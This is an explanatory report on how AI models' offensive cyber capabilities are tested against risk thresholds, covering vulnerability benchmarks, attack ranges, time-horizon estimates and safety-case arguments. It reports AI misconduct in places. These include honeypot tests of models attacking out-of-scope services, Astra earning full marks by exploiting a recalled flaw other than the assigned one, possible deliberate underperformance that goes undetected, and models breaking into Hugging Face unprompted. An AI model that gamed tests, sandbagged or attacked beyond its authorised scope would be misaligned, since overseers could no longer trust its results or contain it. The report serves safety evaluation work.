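Comparisons with older scores are riskier. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber's later score. The newer model may not be worse, because the benchmark has changed. Version v1 keeps the model offline, stops it installing extra software during a run, and has fewer challenges in ordinary programs and V8 than the original. If a developer had set an alert threshold at 35 percent without naming a version, GPT-5.5-Cyber would have crossed it and GPT-5.6 Cyber would have fallen below it.

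A score of zero can also mislead. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks when OpenAI tested it on RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include widely used business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra, running with the access that OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue, refused every task. Astra's result therefore measures its safeguards and does not show what it could do without them.

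OpenAI also built a variant called ExploitGym Honeypot, which places a vulnerable service outside the permitted scope and records whether the model leaves it alone. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93 percent of tests and GPT-5.6 Cyber in 94.49 percent. These results help assess the risk that a model will act without authorisation, but they can't show whether it is above or below a capability threshold.

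### Finding flaws in large programs

A model that can exploit a flaw only after someone has described it still depends on people to find flaws. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find them itself. The May 2026 version, which OpenAI used, has 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model has to produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. A grader runs that input against the flawed program, a copy with the flaw fixed, and the newest release to check whether the model found the intended flaw or a different one.

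This was hard to automate. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace a failure to the part of the code that caused it, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the proof of concept from working. Astra's 85.4 percent and Sol's 79.1 percent come from this improved grading. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reported 69.8 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, before the change, so some of the later gain may come from the grader.

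A pass shows that the model can find and trigger a flaw, but not that it can exploit it. In Lee and Brumley's standard set-up, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 V8 flaws but got beyond the sandbox on only two and achieved code execution on none. A high SEC-bench Pro score is therefore good evidence for a threshold about discovering flaws, such as Karnofsky's second candidate, but weaker evidence for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires working exploits. The benchmark also covers only JavaScript engines and flaws that someone had already found.

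Attackers often have a compiled program but not its source code. OpenAI added SRE-Bench to test whether a model can work out what such a program does. It has 262 compiled files made from 19 privately written programs, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. A challenge counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. Astra solved 88.0 percent at the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, compared with 55.9 and 68.7 percent for Sol. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that on a separate test of web applications, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 percent of the flaws without access to source code. Astra found 32 percent. Evidently, a model that is good at analysing a program it can take apart on its own machine isn't necessarily as good at probing a website from outside.

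### Real products with no planted flaw

All the benchmarks so far have known answers. In FrontierCyber, Irregular gives the model a current, off-the-shelf product and an objective, and testers can verify whether the model achieves it. The testers plant no flaw and plan no route to the objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the model must decide where to look and how to attack. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

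Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular also estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. An attacker with a fixed budget can exploit more flaws when each success costs less.

A success on a real product is strong evidence, but some successes are far more serious than others, and a simple count of solved challenges hides the difference. Astra found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit would not by itself have compromised an ordinary user's browser. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that had permission to read text messages to also alter or delete them.

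Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be. The results did not follow the predictions:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra scored nine points higher on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance may explain some of that gap, but Sol's results also don't show the expected decline from Easy to Hard. Human experts may find a task hard because it is long and tedious, which doesn't necessarily make it hard for a model.

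This is a serious problem for a threshold tied to a tier. Suppose a developer set its alert threshold at one third of Medium challenges and its capability threshold at one third of Hard ones, expecting the alert to come first. Astra, which solved 30 percent of Medium challenges and 39 percent of Hard ones, would have crossed the capability threshold without setting off the alert. Reordering the tiers by the results of Sol, an earlier model, would not have helped much, because its success rate was almost the same on all three. A developer could avoid the inversion by basing the alert on Medium and Hard challenges combined. It could also disregard the tier labels and name the objectives that matter, such as taking over a fully patched database server.

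A different weakness of the Elite tier is that it has only seven challenges. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 21 percent of the time. Astra solved none, which is some reassurance that it can't solve such challenges reliably but doesn't rule out occasional success. Also, if the threshold were regular success at this level, nothing Astra did to real products below it would count.

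### Expert-led work on hardened targets

For the hardest tests, OpenAI's specialists chose real, hardened products and asked Astra to find unknown flaws and compromise the products. The specialists could supervise for safety and check results, but could not contribute ideas or influence the direction of the research. Human researchers working with an AI would normally steer it towards promising code and away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants.

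Astra took 29 hours to produce a working series of exploits that ran code outside a browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version. That took another 12 hours. In the other test that OpenAI described, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in a hardened operating-system kernel and use one of them to gain higher permissions. An attacker would already need access to the machine to use that exploit.

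These tests come closest to the wording of the Critical level because they involve unknown flaws, working exploits, real defences and very little human help. The request to adapt the browser attack was a form of human intervention, but it set a new goal and gave no technical guidance. The main limitation is breadth, since OpenAI describes only two products and gives no overall success rate for its long tests. Outsiders can't yet repeat the work because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws.

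Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently, and OpenAI let Astra use the web while Irregular kept it off the public internet. OpenAI's test also allowed a lot of work, since 64 assistants running for all 41 hours of the browser test would total about 2,600 hours. A developer could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which evaluation it relied on, which is a strong reason to specify the defences and the computing budget before testing starts.

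OpenAI's later work on Linux better shows how many flaws an AI system can exploit within one product. Its automated system, using GPT-6 Cyber, reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and produced working exploits for 948 of them (55 percent). The same system had produced 166 with Sol. PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* points out that these exploits raise the permissions of someone who already has limited access, and don't necessarily allow an attack over the internet.

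## How is the ability to carry out a whole attack tested?

An exploit that raises an intruder's permissions on one machine completes only one stage of an attack. To see whether a model can complete them all, testers connect it to a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks do no harm, and give it a goal and many hours to reach it.

### Why separate skills don't add up to an attack

Small failure rates matter a lot over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. Raising the success rate per step to 99 percent would increase that chance to 72 percent. Keeping the rate at 95 percent but letting the model notice each failure and retry the step once, with the same odds, would help more, increasing its chance of finishing to 92 percent.

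In a real network, one failure can cause others. A wrong guess may lock an account, and a mistaken belief about which machine holds the data can waste hours of later work. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between routes, or repair their own errors. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on short network-attack tasks but only 27 percent on multi-stage scenarios.

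A network can also have weaknesses that no single program has. XBOW, an offensive security company, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that XBOW found many vulnerabilities arise only from a system's configuration or from how individually secure components interact. Even when a flaw was purely in the code, the model performed worse without access to the running system than without the source code.

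### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones to represent a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. The model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and finally take data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

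Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. This is far more than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the record of earlier work as the attempt goes on.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts.

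The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished three. Ten attempts is a small sample, but AISI concluded that a model can become notably more capable between releases under the same name. Alert thresholds are meant to allow for such improvement between assessments.

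### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish the attack, but the later version finished it in three of ten attempts.

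The April failure is weak evidence of how skilled the model is with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. To measure that skill, testers could also run attempts that start beyond that point. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, since Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack before it could finish the seven-step one.

### Average steps or full completions?

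A tester can score a range by the average number of steps completed or by the share of attempts that reach the end. As with ExploitBench, the two scores can rank models differently. This invented example has ten attempts on a 32-step range:

| Model | Result of the ten attempts | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops after step 24 every time | 24.0 | 0 of 10 |
| B | Finishes four times, stops after step 10 six times | 18.8 | 4 of 10 |

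Model A has the higher average but never achieves the attack's purpose. Model B is therefore more dangerous to use without supervision, especially when an attacker can try many targets. If Model B's attempts were independent, it would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The average can also hide how a model improved. Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it completed the whole attack. Its April average of 22 steps implies about 220 steps over ten attempts. The three successes account for 96 of these, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16.

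Completions therefore suit a capability threshold better, but they give little warning, because a model that reaches step 31 every time scores the same as one that fails at step 1. The average number of steps is more useful for an alert threshold, as long as the developer also checks where the model stops, because the last few steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

Partial progress can also be dangerous if a person or another model can help with the rest. Either might get Model A past step 24, after which Model A could complete the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made against a target. A score based only on unaided completions would not measure this, so a threshold that covers uplift needs a separate test in which people or other models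 can help.

### Scenarios based on real incidents

AISI's first two ranges lay out a sequence of steps in advance. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage tests, focuses more on choosing between routes. Irregular starts with a real incident and works out what the attacker had to decide and under what constraints. It records these choices as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new network based on the tree and keeps the network private, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

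The benchmark tests a model at three levels: a single task, one branch of the attack tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Testers can compare the levels to learn whether a model lacks a skill or has it but can't use it at the right moment. They also record how the model fails, for example by losing track of earlier findings or choosing a plan that leads to a dead end.

Some of the simulated networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees whose alertness to deception varies with their job. The benchmark therefore resembles a defended company more closely than The Last Ones does. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully captures the defences and human behaviour of a real organisation.

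GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59 percent, about twice Sol's, and it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. A developer could therefore report either 59 percent or 90 percent for the same model. The average is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance before the defenders respond, and the 90 percent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

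The benchmark does not yet fully cover attacks by several cooperating agents. This gap is significant because a swarm of agents recently sustained an intrusion for several days, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which proposes a way to score the difficulty of whole scenarios. *Introducing SOLVE+* also estimates that a complete operation can take a human expert weeks or months, so the attack in The Last Ones, at 20 hours of human work, is short by comparison.

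### Zero Energy, a hardened range

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route for the model to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual computers.

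The models received no login details and no instructions beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove success, a model had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

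| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

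The share of successful runs separates Sol from the two newer models but not those two from each other. They differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching the goal in roughly a third of the time the other took and for less than half the money.

The jump from no successes to complete success also shows that an all-or-nothing score can give little warning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

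AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models are at its Critical level. The results are good evidence for one part of the definition of that level, the ability to devise new strategies from a high-level goal. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

The evidence is weaker on whether the models can carry out an attack from end to end, because AISI had misconfigured the range. The models could reach internal systems without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from outside and inside the network separately. The goal was also narrow,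 since the models had to obtain control but not use it.

Whether Zero Energy counts as hardened is also debatable. It had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. RAND recommends testing models against active defenders, a standard Zero Energy only partly meets.

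The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

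Other features of the test may have held the models back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

### The cyber time horizon

A range shows what a model can do on one network, but the ranges are too few and too different to show a trend. Researchers track the trend with the cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

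To calculate it, researchers first find out how long each of a large set of tasks takes human experts. They then run a model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds. Longer tasks are usually harder, so success tends to fall as human time rises. The researchers fit a curve to this decline and read off the task length at which it passes 50 or 80 percent. A common choice of curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

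where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. A two-hour task gives p = 1/2. The chance reaches 80 percent when t/h is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. If k were 2, success would fall more steeply around two hours, and the 80 percent horizon would be one hour. Two models can therefore have the same 50 percent horizon but differ in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

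AISI calculates its horizons from short, self-contained tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its original code). It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although this understates what they can do. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. This is how long the task takes a human, and the model might take more or less time.

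AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and to about 94 minutes at the second. Leaving out any single model moved the faster estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

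Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not measure the size of the jump well. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would begin to fall, and the model's horizon could be far longer than 12 hours.

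### Independent estimates

Researchers outside AISI have found broadly similar growth. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found a doubling time of about five months, with a 50 percent horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours.

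| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| METR, software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

These studies' estimates of the growth rate are much closer than their estimates of the horizon. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, or about two years at the rate Peters found. The models in the two studies were less than a year apart, so differences in method probably explain much of the gap. In a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that his models had only one attempt at each task and that his figures for how long humans take were weak. He had based many of those figures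 on hacking competitions, and he agreed with a reader that this might have made his horizons too short.

The choice of human experts matters because a faster expert makes every task count as shorter. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) showed this with data from a hacking competition, where the estimated horizon changed with the share of top human teams that the researchers counted as experts. If one group of experts is twice as fast as another on every task, using the faster group halves the horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged, so the doubling time is the more dependable figure. A capability threshold set at, say, an eight-hour horizon would have to specify which experts' times it was based on.

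It would also have to specify the model's token budget. According to a secondary summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with 10 million tokens instead of two million. Some of that increase may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

Even a precise horizon would not show that a model can complete an attack of the same length. AISI's horizon applies only to tasks like those in its narrow set, none of which requires a long campaign across a network. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight to 12 hours on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. Yet a later version failed four of ten attempts at The Last Ones, an attack AISI estimates at 20 hours, with up to 100 million tokens.

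## When does a test result show that a model is above or below the level?

A test score describes what a model did with particular tools, on a particular budget, against particular targets, while a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. A developer therefore needs an argument to get from the score to a conclusion about the threshold, and the argument depends on the conclusion. To show that the model is above the threshold, the developer needs an example of it doing what the threshold describes, but to show that the model is below, the developer has to show that nobody could produce such an example, whatever tools they gave the model, on any budget a real attacker might have.

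One clean success may be enough to show that a model has a capability, even if nine other attempts fail. A success is clean if the target had the defences that the threshold mentions, the model did the work itself, and it had not seen the answer in training. In the browser test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra first succeeded against a copy that lacked some of the public version's defences, which was weak evidence until Astra repeated the attack on the official release. The Zero Energy runs were good evidence that two models could take over the network's research section from where they started, but not that they could get in from outside, because a misconfiguration let them skip that stage.

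The wording of a threshold determines how many successes a developer needs to show that a model has reached it. The first condition of OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, so one exploit can't meet it, but one exploit for each of many products could. The second condition has no such word, so a single complete attack of the kind it describes would meet it. If a threshold requires a model to succeed regularly, the developer has to estimate a rate, which takes far more attempts.

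The direction of a test's bias determines which results it casts doubt on. Weak tools and small budgets make scores too low, which is a reason to doubt a failure but not a success. Leaked answers and absent defenders make scores too high, so a failure under those conditions is still credible. A model that can't get through an undefended network won't get through the same network with defenders.

### The argument for ruling out

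*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to rule out dangerous cyber abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. The template uses an inability argument, which is an argument that the model couldn't do the damage even without safeguards.

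The worked example concerns a person without technical expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the standard of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next type of attacker up. In condensed form, the argument has six premises:

1. The developer has identified the threats that matter, including the easiest ways to cause serious harm.
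2. The test tasks are good substitutes for the real work.
3. The pass mark corresponds to the ability of the more skilled attacker.
4. The tests cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model.
5. The model scored below the pass mark, and nobody made a serious error in running or interpreting the tests.
6. The testers drew out as much ability as the attacker could.

The developer starts with the easiest threats because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is weaker for models with uneven skills. Astra solved a larger share of FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than of its Medium ones, so failing a supposedly easier task doesn't mean a model will fail a harder one. Intelligence agencies may also know of attack methods that the developer doesn't. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring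 after release and on withdrawing the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that harm could come too fast for this, that monitoring may miss what people do with openly released models, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template also assumes a human attacker. In 2024 it described AI systems acting autonomously as still speculative. A developer that wanted to rule out OpenAI's Critical level today would have to add autonomous attacks, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with no malicious user involved.

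The second premise, about substitute tasks, is easier to satisfy when showing that a model is below the level than when showing that it is above it. A capture-the-flag task with a planted flaw is much easier than real hacking, so passing it proves little, but a model that can't find a planted flaw in a small program probably can't find an unknown one in a browser. That inference fails if the model got stuck on something irrelevant, as Mythos Preview did in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower. A developer under commercial pressure might also choose tasks that its model happens to do badly. Separate scores can also miss what a model achieves by combining its skills. Outside review of the tasks would help with all three problems.

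To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices perform on the same tasks without the model. The best evidence would come from experiments, but volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues considered the shortage of reliable data on human uplift a weakness of any safety case of this kind. A threshold for autonomous attacks doesn't require this comparison, but the developer has to derive a pass mark from words like "many" and "hardened".

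The fourth premise requires more than one kind of test. An attacker with some technical skill might get little from chatting with a model but a lot from building an agent around it, so testers should test both. Zero Energy covered only models acting autonomously, and according to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The argument can be weak even if each premise is plausible. If each of the six premises had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. This is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the model is below the threshold, because a model can be harmless even if the developer's argument for it is bad. The template treats claims as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggested attaching probabilities to them as a next step.

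### What makes a result too low

The hardest premise to support is that testers drew out all of a model's ability. Drawing it out, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, adding tools, training the model further on relevant examples, and improving the software that runs it as an agent. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers repeat this until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Ideally, testers would stop only when they know of no method likely to produce a large gain.

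Even if testers know of no way to improve the model's performance, somebody else may. Companies and criminals have reasons to keep their improvements secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The template deals with this by setting a more conservative threshold, so that a modest outside improvement doesn't make the model dangerous. How much effort testers should put in also depends on the attacker they are representing. Simple prompts might be enough for a beginner, but not for an intelligence service. OpenAI describes its results for Astra as a lower bound because more training, longer runs or different software might reveal further abilities.

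A capable model can score low on a test because it refuses the tasks. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of OpenAI's tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, but it completed 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Tests with refusals on are still useful, but they support a different argument, that safeguards prevent the model from doing damage it is capable of. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test before and after adding safeguards, and again as close to release as possible.

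If testers can't remove the refusals, they can count each one as a success. OpenAI does this for biology. On one set of questions, Astra scored 63 percent, below the 80 percent mark that OpenAI took from experts, but counting refusals as successes raised the score to 90 percent. This adjustment is cautious, but it becomes uninformative when refusals are very common. If a model refused 97 percent of a set of hacking tasks, its adjusted score would be at least 97 percent even if it had no hacking skill.

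Small computing budgets have a similar effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Small budgets had been reasonable while models made little use of longer runs, but models appeared to start making more use of them with the models of November 2025.

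On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If its success rate followed that pattern exactly, it would be 17.5 percent at ten million. With an alert threshold of 20 percent, a developer that stopped at ten million tokens would report that the model was below the threshold, even though it would be above it at 50 million.

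A fixed token budget understates a model's ability most on long attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a task takes a skilled human. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80 percent horizon from about two hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend among models of the past year about 60 percent steeper, so a small budget can lead a developer to underestimate the pace of progress as well as the current level.

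Testers can check whether a token budget was large enough by testing at several budgets and plotting the success rate. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't change the result, although better tools might. Irregular has proposed another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This should fall as longer runs start to succeed, then rise as the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible place to stop when estimating what an ordinary criminal would pay, but not when ruling out attacks by a state, which might pay ten times as much to get into a power grid.

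Finally, a model may recognise a test or underperform on purpose, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing so covertly.

### What makes a result too high

A benchmark is contaminated if its answers, or material that reveals them, were in the model's training data. OpenAI found evidence of this in Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different published flaw, exploited that instead, and earned full marks for running its own code. ExploitGym would have rejected the result, because its graders check that the model used the intended flaw.

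An exploit that a model recalls from training is still dangerous on any machine that hasn't been patched, so it would count towards a threshold for attacks that use known flaws. But it is poor evidence for the first condition of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the model to find flaws that nobody has published.

Astra's 39 percent on OpenAI's newer version of the test is better evidence, but that version has only 20 flaws, so the uncertainty around the score could be as wide as 21 to 60 percent. Contamination can't explain the two zero-days that Astra found during this test, since no public account of them existed. Once a new benchmark's flaws are public, the next model may train on them, so the developer has to keep building new versions or keep its tasks private.

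Answers can also leak from the test itself. In a biology test that OpenAI is retiring, testers withheld the number of correct answers from the model, but some versions worked it out from the name of a setting. OpenAI discovered this by reading records of the model's work, and would have missed it by looking only at the scores.

Another problem is saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate them. OpenAI has retired two tests it used to assess the High level, its internal capture-the-flag set and the public benchmark CVE-Bench. A near-perfect score on these tests is good evidence that a model has the skills they test, but it can't show whether the model is just above High or already at Critical. A developer with only saturated tests therefore has no basis for ruling out the next level. The old tests can still help with small or specialised models,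 which may fail them.

Testers can keep a saturated test useful by making it harder, which is partly why AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and runs them with simple software. Without the limit, models succeed so often on its narrow tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI's method is reasonable for comparing models over time, but the resulting horizons can't show that a model is below the level.

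The main reason to doubt successes on a cyber range is the lack of defenders. AISI's first two ranges had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had only automated protection. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh saying the results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". Irregular's short tasks give some reason to think the lack of defenders matters, since Astra succeeded every time at exploitation but only about half the time at evasion.

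Defenders may not always notice an AI agent's activity. AISI reported that when it let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, with the same defences as the live version, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. This was one product in one environment. A team of analysts with better tools might detect far more, but many companies have only basic alerts.

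Other simplifications can make a range easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. Zero Energy was small, used no cloud services, and had software patched only to a date before September 2026. It also had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which often make a real company easier to attack. The two Astra models' successes therefore show that they can take over a hardened network that nobody is watching, but it is still unknown whether they could do so with a good security team watching.

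### What a few attempts can establish

Long tests are expensive, so testers often make only ten attempts. Even if the test is otherwise perfect, the observed success rate may be some distance from the true one. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Over many tests, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. For three successes in ten, the middle of the interval is 0.356 and the margin is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent.

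When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, a one-sided bound is more natural. If the true success rate is r, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when r is about 26 percent. Ten failures therefore do not rule out, at the 5 percent level, a model that succeeds one time in four.

| Result | True success rates compatible with it (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
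| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 11 of 11 | At least 76% |

The first three rows are close to AISI's results. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the later version in six of ten, and the two intervals overlap heavily. If two equally able models made ten attempts each and finished nine in total, a split of six to three or more uneven would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this gave AISI a further reason to think it was stronger.

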